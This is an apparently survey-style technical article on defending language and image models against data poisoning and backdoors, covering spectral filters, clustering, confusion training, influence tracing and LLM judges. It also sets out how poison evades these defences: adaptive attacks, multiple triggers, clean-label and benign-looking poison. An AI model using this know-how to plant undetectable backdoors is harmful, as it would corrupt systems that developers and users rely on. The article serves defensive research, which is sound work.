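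Three anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag departures from it, each ran on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together. A language-model judge also assessed every question and answer for relevance, safety and privacy. Five of these ten setups caught no poisoned examples.

Furukawa and Oprea summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. Recall R is another name for the true positive rate. The score is

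F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. It is low if either measure is low, and it reaches 1 only when a filter flags every poisoned example and nothing else. The best detector, CVDD applied to the answers, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. The researchers had removed duplicate texts first, so these scores mean that the detector caught about 38 of 98 distinct poisoned answers and also flagged about 65 clean ones.

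This filter would remove only about 1.3% of the clean data, but it would leave roughly 60 poisoned examples. That is probably too many, because in a separate experiment with 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8% of training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

Even this result depends on information a defender wouldn't have. Furukawa and Oprea set the detectors to flag 2% of the data because they knew that about 2% was poisoned. They also learned which combination was best only afterwards, since the same detector scored zero when applied to the questions. The judge's F1 was 0.024, hardly better than the 0.02 expected from flagging 2% of the examples at random. It caught about four poisoned examples and flagged more than 200 clean ones.

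### Meaning that no single example contains

A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily have done better on the maths data. A judge that decides on each example separately (a pointwise filter) must give identical text the same verdict, whatever its source. If clean data contains examples just like the poisoned ones, the judge can't remove the poison without removing those clean examples too.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 film recommendations, and 150 of them are for French films, when ordinary data would contain about 100. Recommending a French film is normal, and such an answer is only 1.5 times as likely in this set as in ordinary data, so a judge that reads the answers one by one has no good reason to flag any of them. But the excess is obvious across the whole set, because random variation would typically change the count by only about 10. The hidden pattern could also be a link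 between questions and answers, such as French recommendations that appear mostly when the question mentions rain.

Someone who thinks of counting French films can find this tilt and correct it by deleting about 50 of the recommendations. They don't need to know which 50 the attacker added, which the text doesn't show. Thinking of the right thing to count is hard, because there are endless possible patterns and many will look slightly unusual by chance. A judge that first reads many examples together, as the two-stage judge does, has some chance of noticing such a pattern if it is strong enough and easy to put into words.

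*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can use harmless-looking data to introduce harmful behaviour without detection. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two of these attacks and gave GPT-5 a description of each, including the code that connected innocent-looking answers to hidden meanings. For each attack, GPT-5 removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Because it knew the code, it could judge each example separately, but a real defender would have to discover the code first. Even a full description isn't always enough, as GPT-5 had one for the researchers' own poison and still failed.

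## Finding outliers in a model's internal representations

Some defenders train a model on the suspect data, then examine how the model represents each example. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a truck and labels it "deer". Only the trigger links the picture to the label, so a model that learns to rely on the trigger may represent the picture differently from pictures of real deer. A defender can look for that difference without knowing what the trigger is.

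### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed an early method that needs no trusted data. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's representation of every training example, and group the examples by class.
3. Compress each representation to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
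4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its group.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two groups even when a class is clean. The simplest check is to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes split into fairly equal groups, 70/30 at worst, whereas poison that made up 15% of a class usually ended up in a group of about 15%. A defender can also compute a silhouette score, which is higher when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other. The most reliable check was to train a new model without one of the groups and then have it classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new model mostly classifies them as stop signs.

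On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the same procedure was applied to raw pixels. It made no errors on American traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade the method.

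These tests were fairly easy because they used a lot of poison, all of it mislabelled. The retraining check depends on those wrong labels, since the new model has no other class to assign a correctly labelled poisoned picture to. Even in these tests, the silhouette score was less reliable. For traffic warning signs, it was 0.09 with and without poison. Tao and colleagues later found that the scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing natural triggers, and many clean sets scored higher.

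### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) scored each example instead of sorting the examples into two groups. The defender again trains a network on the suspect data and examines one class at a time. For a class of n examples, let R(xᵢ) be the representation of example i, a list of d numbers, and let R̄ be the class average. Subtracting R̄ from every representation and stacking the results as rows gives the centred n × d matrix M.

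The top right singular vector of M, written v, is the direction in which the centred representations vary most. Each example's outlier score is

τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

or its squared distance from the class average, measured only along v. The defender estimates an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking, and trains a new network on what remains. For a class of 5,000 pictures and a limit of 5%, that means removing 375.

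The method works if the poison makes v the direction of greatest variation. In one experiment, the two largest singular values, which measure the spread in the two widest directions, were 1,017 and 892 for clean images of cats. After the researchers added images of cars with a trigger, labelled "cat", the values rose to 1,884 and 1,031, so the poison had created one direction with far more spread than any other.

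Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, using small coloured marks as triggers. In their eight main attacks, the filter left at most 7 of 500 poisoned pictures when the poison equalled 10% of the target class. At 5%, it left between 0 and 57 of 250. In every case, the attack success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

### How far apart the groups must be

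Tran and colleagues also proved when this separation must work. Let μ_C and μ_P be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples in a class, let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖μ_C − μ_P‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off along v separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall short of it.

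Taking the square root gives a minimum gap of σ·√(6/ε) between the averages. At 5% poison, that is √120, or about 11 standard deviations. At 0.1%, which is five pictures in a class of 5,000, it is √6,000, or about 77 standard deviations. The required gap is about seven times as wide when the poison is 50 times rarer.

Rare poison needs a wider gap to be detected because it adds little to the overall spread. If a fraction ε of the pictures is poisoned, the poison adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap to the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned averages. With a gap of 11σ, 5% poison adds about 5.7σ², easily enough to determine the direction v. At 0.1%, the same gap adds only about 0.12σ², and v will probably follow some ordinary difference among the clean pictures.

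These figures apply to an unlimited supply of data. For a finite data set, Tran and colleagues prove a version with 10 in place of 6, which raises the gaps to about 14σ and 100σ. They did not try to find the smallest possible constants, and the filter can succeed with a narrower gap than the theorem requires. A defender can't check the condition directly, because measuring the gap requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

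### What SPECTRE adds

The guarantee compares the gap with the widest spread in any direction, but poison often differs from clean data in a direction where clean examples vary little. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, showed that this can make the spectral filter fail. They used a single coloured pixel as a trigger on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned pictures, filtering and retraining cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%, and with 125 it rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean pictures and left the poison in place. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison in tests with 250 poisoned pictures, so the result evidently depends on the trigger and the classes involved.

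SPECTRE first reduces each representation from 4,096 numbers to a smaller number, keeping the directions with the most variation. It then estimates the average μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples. The covariance records how much the representations vary in each direction and how the directions are related. SPECTRE uses robust estimates, which limit the effect of a corrupted minority. The next step, whitening, rescales each reduced representation hᵢ:

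h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2) · (hᵢ − μ̂)

After whitening, clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 5% of the class is poison shifted by 6 in the second direction. The variances are 100 and about 2.7, so the original spectral filter uses the first direction and misses the poison. Whitening changes the variances to 1 and 2.7, so the second direction now has the larger variance.

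SPECTRE then scores each whitened example with

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Q gives more weight to directions that still vary unusually after whitening. When α is 0, every direction counts equally, and as α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the largest variance. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, a compromise that can catch poison spread across several directions.

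The robust estimates matter because an ordinary covariance includes the poison's own spread, so whitening with it partly scales that spread away. In the test with 250 poisoned pictures, SPECTRE caught 131 without whitening, 203 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 249 with the robust version. In all tests with pixel triggers or faint periodic patterns, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less. It also caught every picture in nine sets of 62 to 250 correctly labelled poisoned pictures.

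The researchers made the tests easier for the defence by setting the number of removals to 1.5 times the true number of poisoned pictures. The guarantee for the robust estimates also assumes that clean representations follow a bell curve in every direction.

### Why the gap shrinks for benign-looking poison

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why mislabelled poison is usually separated from clean data in a model's internal representations. The network may learn to respond too strongly to the trigger, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Or it may learn a separate rule for the poisoned pictures that ignores the features it uses for clean ones.

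A correct label removes much of this conflict. A poisoned picture of a deer labelled "deer" already has the features of a deer, so the trigger has less to outweigh and the picture's representation can stay near those of clean pictures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned and correctly labelled. The researchers gave the filter the poisoned class and had it flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, it flagged no poisoned pictures, although 135 pictures chosen at random would have included about 17.

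Defences can sometimes find poisoned pictures even when their labels are correct. SPECTRE removed all the poison from sets where the pictures had been made hard to recognise and given a black-and-white patch in each corner, so that relying on the patches would help the network classify them.

Using several triggers weakens the signal by dividing the poison into smaller groups. If 5% of a class is poisoned, split equally among three unrelated triggers, each trigger appears in about 1.7% of the class and may shift the representations in a different direction. Each group, treated as a separate attack, would need a gap of about 19σ to meet the spectral condition, compared with 11σ if all the poison shared one trigger. When Hayase and colleagues divided 500 poisoned pictures between two pixel triggers, the attack succeeded 91% of the time after spectral filtering, compared with 0.4% for one trigger.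 Abbasi and colleagues note that many classical defences also struggle with triggers that differ from picture to picture.

A natural-looking trigger may resemble something already in the clean examples. If many clean cats wear hats, the clean pictures already vary along the direction that represents hats, and poisoned cats in hats won't lie far outside that range. But variety within a class isn't enough to defeat the filter. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with mislabelled cars, the filter still removed every poisoned picture.

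### Attacks that remove the separation

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who controls both the data and the training run, and who trains the model to represent poisoned inputs much like clean ones. In their tests, filtering with spectral signatures normally left 0.6% to 2.4% of the poison. Against this attacker, it left 47% to 69%, and models retrained on the filtered data had attack success rates of 90% to 97%. Activation clustering also failed, with success rates of 74% to 96% after retraining. A defender who trains the model themselves doesn't face this attack.

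Qi and colleagues then showed that controlling the data alone can be enough. They put 150 poisoned pictures (0.3% of the data) into CIFAR-10 and compared six earlier attacks with two they designed to avoid separation. The table gives the lowest and highest averages for each group of attacks.

| Detector | Poison caught, six earlier attacks | Poison caught, two adaptive attacks | Clean pictures flagged, adaptive attacks |
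|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 10% to 13% | 4.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 0% to 7% | 0.5% |

After SPECTRE filtered the training data and the model was retrained, the two adaptive attacks still worked on 69% and 95% of images containing the trigger. Activation clustering had already missed all the poison in two of the earlier attacks, so its failure against the adaptive attacks is weaker evidence that their design helped them evade detection.

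The adaptive attacks had limits. One succeeded 76.5% of the time without any defence, compared with 89% for its ordinary version. Both adaptive attacks were much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned pictures. Even with 150, someone who already knew which pictures were poisoned could still see some difference between them and the clean ones.

The choice of network also affects how much poison a defence catches. The tests in the table used a small network, which has about 270,000 parameters in the version the researchers later described. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that SPECTRE caught 78% and 90% of the poison from the same two attacks on CIFAR-10 with a network of 11.2 million parameters. On German traffic signs, with the same type of network, it caught none. A defender could therefore benefit from trying several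 networks, but a clean result from all of them would still not prove that the data is free of poison.

### Training a model to expose the poison

In the same work, Qi and colleagues argue that defenders give up an advantage when they train normally and hope that a gap appears between poisoned and clean examples. Once an attacker has handed over the data, only the defender controls the training, so they can train a model specifically to make poisoned examples stand out, even if that model is useless for anything else.

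Their method, confusion training, starts with a network trained on the suspect data. The defender continues training it on that data mixed with trusted pictures, which get extra weight and new random wrong labels at every step. The network stops recognising ordinary horses or trucks, but the link between the trigger and the target class can survive because the trusted pictures don't contain the trigger. The defender then flags examples whose listed labels the network still predicts. To sharpen the result, the defender repeats the process on the examples the network fits best.

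Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, confusion training caught 96% to 100% of the poison and flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean pictures. It caught 94% and 98% of the poison from the two adaptive attacks on traffic signs, where SPECTRE had caught none. The defender needs a small trusted set, 250 to 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The method also depends on the model still linking the trigger to its label after the ordinary links between pictures and labels are broken. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) argues that some clean-label triggers are so closely entangled with the normal features of their class that confusion training fails to detect them.

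ASSET trains a detector with two opposing aims. On a trusted set, the detector learns to give every class nearly the same score. The training measures unevenness as the variance of the k class scores:

L = (1/k) · Σ (fⱼ − f̄)²

where fⱼ is the score for class j and f̄ is the average score. On the suspect data, the detector learns to do the reverse and make its scores uneven. The two effects roughly cancel for clean examples, because similar examples appear in both sets. Poisoned examples appear only in the suspect data, so their scores become uneven and the defender can flag them. If the data has labels, the second aim can use ordinary prediction loss instead.

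When poison is rare, the clean examples dominate the suspect data and the difference can disappear. ASSET therefore first uses a smaller model to pick out the most suspicious examples, then applies the second aim only to those. Pan and colleagues tested it alongside seven earlier detectors in 56 attack settings. Only ASSET detected a clean-label attack that used imperceptible noise.

ASSET assumes that less than half the data is poisoned, that poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data, and that the defender has some trusted examples, which don't need labels. The main tests used 1,000 trusted examples. Pan and colleagues justify this approach with a statistical result that some detector can tell two distributions apart without error if they have no examples in common. But choosing that detector may require knowing what the poison looks like, so the result doesn't conflict with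 the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues. If the poison is a cat in a hat or a short, correct answer about software, the assumption that it never occurs naturally in clean data may be false.

Both proactive methods also depend on the trusted set being clean. If it contains the trigger, the defender may train the detector to treat the trigger as normal.

### Recognising a failed filter

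Ordinary accuracy does not show whether a filter has missed the poison. In most of the experiments by Hayase and colleagues, the retrained networks scored between 92.5% and 93.5% on clean pictures, whether or not the backdoor had survived.

A more useful sign of failure is that the removed examples look like a random sample of their class. Tan and Shokri found that the spectral filter removed clean and poisoned examples at about the same rate once their representations were no longer separated. On CIFAR-10, the filter discarded roughly 46% of the target class, so random removal would have left about 54% of the poison. The filter left 47% with one network and 63% with the other.

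A defender can't calculate these rates without knowing which examples are poisoned, but can look for something the removed examples share. Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each group and could see a stop sign with a sticker in the group from the speed-limit class. For film reviews, they listed the main words in each group. The poisoned group came from the negative reviews, but its words included "good" and "fun", along with the trigger.

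If the examples a filter selects look random, that can also mean the data contained no poison. Spectral signatures removes a fixed quota from every class, and it discarded 15% of CIFAR-10 when Qi and colleagues ran it on clean data. Even if the selected examples share a feature, that doesn't prove they are poisoned. When poison is correctly labelled and looks natural, a person might see nothing wrong with the selected examples even if the filter has worked.

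### Applying these methods to language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which have fixed classes that a defender can examine one at a time. A language model that writes free text has no such classes, so the defender has to decide how to group the examples and which part of each text to take a representation from. A poor choice could hide a small difference between poisoned and clean examples behind variation in subject or length.

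Models for program code have provided some of the closest tests. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) notes that spectral signatures had detected simple triggers well in simple code models, but that their value against stealthier triggers was unclear. The researchers tried several singular vectors instead of only the first, which makes sense if the poison isn't the largest source of variation. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate in every setting it examined, even with 1% of the data poisoned. If poison made up 1% of a single class, the condition by Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 24σ.

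In image tests, Pan and colleagues found that detectors based on representations performed much worse when the defender fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch, because the poisoned examples were harder to tell from clean ones. Developers usually adapt language models by fine-tuning, so the same problem may arise there, though the size of the effect may differ for text. The four representation filters that failed on the *Phantom Transfer* data also had no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples with.

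## Judging examples by their effect on training

A poisoned example can read well and have an ordinary representation, but the attack fails unless the example changes what the model learns. Some defences therefore examine how examples affect training. Poison is harder to detect this way if it also helps the model with its intended task, because a defender looking for damage may only see the model improve.

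### How a helpful example can teach a backdoor

The influence of a training example is how much it changes the model's loss or behaviour on a chosen test input. The most direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples would take 50,000 extra training runs, so researchers usually estimate influence from gradients.

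Suppose one training step on an example z changes the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and η is the step size. The loss on a set of trusted validation examples then changes by about

ΔL_val ≈ −η · ⟨∇L_val, ∇ℓ(z)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the step lowers the validation loss and the example counts as helpful. A simple filter drops every example with a negative sum.

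Take a model with only two parameters. The gradient of the clean validation loss is (1, 0), so a small change in the second parameter has no effect on clean data. The gradient for the hidden behaviour is (0, 1), where a lower loss means that the model shows the behaviour more readily. A poisoned example has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). With a step size of 0.1, one training step on it has two effects:

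- clean validation loss: −0.1 × (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = −0.08
- hidden-behaviour loss: −0.1 × (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) = −0.06

Training on the poisoned example improves the model on clean data and also teaches it the hidden behaviour, so a filter that drops only unhelpful examples keeps it. A stricter cut-off would make things worse. A clean example with the gradient (0.5, 0) lowers the validation loss by only 0.05, so the filter would discard it before the poisoned one. More clean validation data wouldn't help, because none of it would contain the trigger.

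The formula is accurate only for small steps, and the gradients change as training continues. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up the products over several saved versions of the model. Classical influence functions estimate where training would settle if z had slightly more weight, which brings in the inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how the loss curves:

ΔL_val ≈ −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z), per unit of extra weight

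Scores of this kind do find ordinary mistakes. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, some with randomly wrong labels, and used 5,000 trusted pictures as the reference. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked as most harmful to the trusted loss raised test accuracy by 1.06 percentage points. The gain was 3.20 points when they measured the classifier's raw score for the correct class instead of the loss. Trusted data exposes wrong labels because they pull the model away from correct answers, which compatible poison doesn't do.

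Influence is one way of doing data valuation, which means scoring examples by what they contribute to some goal. Another, Data Shapley, averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets and needs far too many training runs for large data sets. Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, avoid training the main model altogether. Their basic score is

score(x) = average similarity of x to trusted examples − average similarity of x to other training examples

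A further term lowers the score if a classifier trained on the trusted data assigns the example's label a low probability. KAIROS ran up to 50 times faster than the strongest earlier methods, and Zhu and colleagues report that it also detects noise, wrong labels and poison better. But the score is a proxy for the effect on training, so a correctly labelled example that closely resembles the trusted data gets a high score, whatever else a model learns from it.

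### Poison that the model learns too quickly

A model trained only on trusted pictures has a high loss on a truck labelled "airplane", so Turner and colleagues' simple check was to look at the pictures with the highest loss. But if the model is trained on the poisoned data itself, it learns the trigger and then predicts the false label easily, so its loss on the poisoned pictures is unusually low.

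Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes.

A defender can't simply delete the pictures with the lowest loss. The average hides some poisoned pictures whose loss is still high, and certain attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. If the defender waits longer, many clean pictures have a low loss too. The method therefore widens the gap before using it. In the early part of training, it minimises the average of

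sign(ℓᵢ − 0.5) · ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The sign is +1 when the loss is above 0.5 and −1 when it is below. Training lowers the loss on an example as usual until it reaches 0.5, then starts pushing it back up. Clean examples tend to stay near that level, while poisoned ones are so easy to learn that they slip further below it. After 20 of the 100 passes, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training it minimises

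average loss on the remaining data − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the isolated examples. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, even though most of the poison is still in the training data.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% without the defence. The method isolates some examples even when none are poisoned, but accuracy on unpoisoned data fell only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%. When half the data was poisoned, isolating just 1% of it still reduced success rates to between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested. With 70% of the data poisoned, two of the four still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

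In the main test, the method cut the success rates of the two clean-label attacks from over 99% to 0.09% and 0%. It presumably worked despite the correct labels because the trigger still gave the model an easy shortcut. The method was weaker against an attack that blends a second image into the whole picture, which still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on German traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble patterns in clean photographs. This may be only part of the reason, since one of the clean-label attacks adds a wave pattern across the whole picture and was among the easiest to remove.

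This method assumes that the model learns the hidden behaviour faster than the real task. That may well not hold for brief, correct answers that carry a slight preference for one country. They have no single trigger or target class, and the answers with the lowest loss might simply be the most predictable ones.

### Groups that don't help each other

A defender can also test whether a group of examples helps the model learn the rest. Jin and colleagues proved a result that allows this without trusted data. It assumes that the data set consists of two groups, and that no part of one helps the model learn any part of the other. For each possible subset, the defender trains a model on a random sample of it and measures the error on the whole subset. The smallest subset that reaches the lowest error must come entirely from one group, because the defender could always remove one group's examples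 from a mixed subset without increasing the error.

Checking every subset is impossible, so incompatibility clustering uses an approximation:

1. Train a model on a random part of the current set, which at first is all the data.
2. Compute the loss on every example and keep those with the lowest loss as the new current set.
3. Repeat with a smaller set each time, then put the final subset aside and start again on what remains.
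4. Train one model on each subset and have it classify the others. It votes for a subset if it predicts more than half of the listed labels.
5. Weight the votes by subset size, and keep every subset that gets more than half of the total.

The voting step assumes that most of the data is clean. It also assumes that a model trained on clean data will give an answer different from the listed label on most poisoned examples.

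Jin and colleagues tested the defence in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and it brought the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of them. It worked in 41 of 45 clean-label scenarios but only 12 of the 24 CIFAR-10 scenarios in which the trigger was a larger image, such as a peace sign. Its successes fell from 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of a source class was poisoned to 36 of 55 when 20% was. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was about 91%, compared with 93% after training on unpoisoned data.

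The good clean-label result depends on the poison used in these tests, heavily altered pictures that lower accuracy on other classes. Khaddaj and colleagues also tried a plainer poison, which only adds a trigger to correctly labelled pictures. With 10% poison, incompatibility clustering raised accuracy on triggered test pictures from 52% to only 71%, compared with 86% on clean pictures. Against the heavily altered pictures, the same defence had restored triggered accuracy to about 86%.

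The voting step probably explains part of this difference. A model trained on clean birds correctly classifies an intact bird with a small patch in the corner, so it votes to keep the poisoned subset. The plain pictures are probably also compatible with clean bird pictures.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. Their detector therefore looks for the feature whose examples most strongly reinforce one another, and it doesn't require the poison to be harmful.

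Their definition starts with an output f(z; S′), which measures how clearly a model trained on the subset S′ favours the listed label of picture z. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average output on pictures that have φ when exactly k other pictures with φ are in the training subset. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

If adding a 251st picture with a red square raised the average output on other red-square pictures from 1.00 to 1.02, the red square's strength at k = 250 would be 0.02. A rare dog breed is also a strong feature, because each picture of it helps the model recognise the breed. The presence of sky is a weak feature. The defence assumes that the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature that appears in the same number of pictures.

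A defender doesn't know which feature to test, so the method estimates how every training picture affects every other one. The researchers train many models on random subsets and fit an approximation in which each picture i adds a fixed weight w(z, i) to the output on z. For any group of pictures G, the strength of whatever they share is then approximately

average over z in G of [ average w(z, i) for i in G − average w(z, i) for i outside G ]

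The group with the highest value should be the poison. Finding that group exactly is too hard, so the method starts from a random group and keeps swapping one picture for another as long as the value improves. It runs this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, scores pictures by how often they end up in the chosen groups, and removes the highest-scoring 10%.

In eight tests on CIFAR-10, four of them with clean-label poison, accuracy on triggered pictures after retraining was between 83% and 85%. The tests included the plain clean-label poison that incompatibility clustering had handled poorly, for which accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

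This defence needed far more computation than the others, as the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each test. The measurement can also fail when there is too much poison. In a test with 5% relabelled pictures, models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger completely, so one more poisoned picture added nothing and the measured strength was near zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But the researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one had worked.

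Every data set has a strongest feature, so the detector removes examples even from a clean one, quite possibly the rare dogs. It will also miss a trigger that is no stronger than the natural features around it. A weak trigger makes a less reliable backdoor, but an attacker may be satisfied with one that works on a third of inputs. If such poison lowers accuracy on some other class, incompatibility clustering might still catch it.

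### Measuring the unwanted behaviour

In the two-parameter example, the defender mistakenly measured only clean loss. If the defender measures influence on the hidden behaviour, the poisoned example scores 0.6 and an example with the gradient (0.5, 0) scores zero. Influence can therefore reveal poison that helps the intended task, if the defender knows which behaviour to measure.

In their work on label errors, Li and colleagues ran a demanding test of this on a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on science questions with answers and written explanations. In the poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in a particular context and the answer was wrong. Other examples had the same trigger in a different context and a correct answer, so searching for the trigger alone would have flagged clean data too. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of test prompts.

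TracIn then ranked the training examples by their influence on triggered test prompts. The researchers summarised each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one. The results depended on what they measured:

| Quantity measured on the triggered prompts | Average precision of TracIn |
|---|---|
| The model's score for the specified answer | 0.872 |
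| The score's lead over the best other answer | 0.782 |
| Loss averaged over the whole response | 0.481 |
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.104 |

Removing the top 10% of examples in the best ranking and retraining reduced the attack success rate to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy. The poison affected the answer, which is a tiny part of the response, so averaging over every word diluted the signal. When the researchers corrupted the explanations instead, the loss on the explanation was the better measure. The choice of estimator also mattered, as three other gradient methods reached only 0.18 to 0.22 when they used the score for the specified answer.

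Even a defender who has the trigger can fail by measuring the wrong part of the response. Someone screening a new data set is worse off, because they usually have neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour.

Tracing poisoned examples is much easier after an incident. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents RepT, a method that starts from a prompt that has already produced a bad response. RepT summarises each training example by two lists of numbers: the model's representation at the end of the prompt, and the gradient that shows how the representation at the start of the response would have to change. It looks for training examples whose summaries resemble that of the bad response. With 250 backdoored examples among 5,000, at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 results were poisoned in all three models tested. Six standard influence methods did little better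 than chance.

This was a favourable test for RepT because the poisoned prompts and the test prompts all began with the same artificial trigger. In the science-question experiment, where triggers also appeared in harmless examples, a simpler method that compares only representations flagged those examples about twice as often as random selection did.

### Choosing a behaviour in advance

A defender can sometimes name a broad class of unwanted behaviour without having seen an attack. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find data that weakens safety training, the problem that quality selection had failed to solve. They collected 43,469 examples of unsafe answers and compared their gradients with those of 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that pushed a model most strongly towards unsafe answers.

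The researchers attacked the fine-tuned models with harmful requests followed by an optimised string of characters. The attack worked on 47.7% of requests for a Qwen model trained on all the data and on 37% after the gradient filter. Using a language-model judge to remove the same share of data barely changed the rate, which was 47.3%. The gradient filter also lowered the rate for a Llama model (from 38% to 30%) and an Olmo model (from 48% to 41%), mostly with little loss of ability. These gains are useful but partial, and they required deleting about 188,000 examples. Nobody had deliberately poisoned this data, so the result shows that gradients can find some harmless-looking examples with a bad effect, but it doesn't show that they would find an attacker's examples.

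A second experiment came closer to poisoning. Training a model on code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 flawed and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen flawed example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). The harmful answers came from models that were already misaligned.

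In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a simple formula to predict when a small Llama model refuses a request, then estimated how each of 200 training examples would change the formula. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended parts of the formula improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all of them. However, on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula was right only 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

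A defender could test for a list of such behaviours, including unsafe answers, flattery and political bias. But an attacker can choose a behaviour that isn't on the list, such as a preference for one brand of camera. Every test will also rank some examples highest, even if the data doesn't teach the behaviour being tested, so a high rank alone is weak evidence of poison.

### The cost of tracing influence

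Until recently, most of these checks required too much computation and storage to use on large language models. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that storing full gradients for 10,000 examples on a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 140 terabytes. Their method, RISE, uses only the gradient at the model's output layer. This is the product of the prediction error and the final representation, both of which are available as soon as the model has processed the text. SimpleLoRIF, the method behind the Tulu 3 filter, uses the last four blocks of layers and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

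| Method | Model | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
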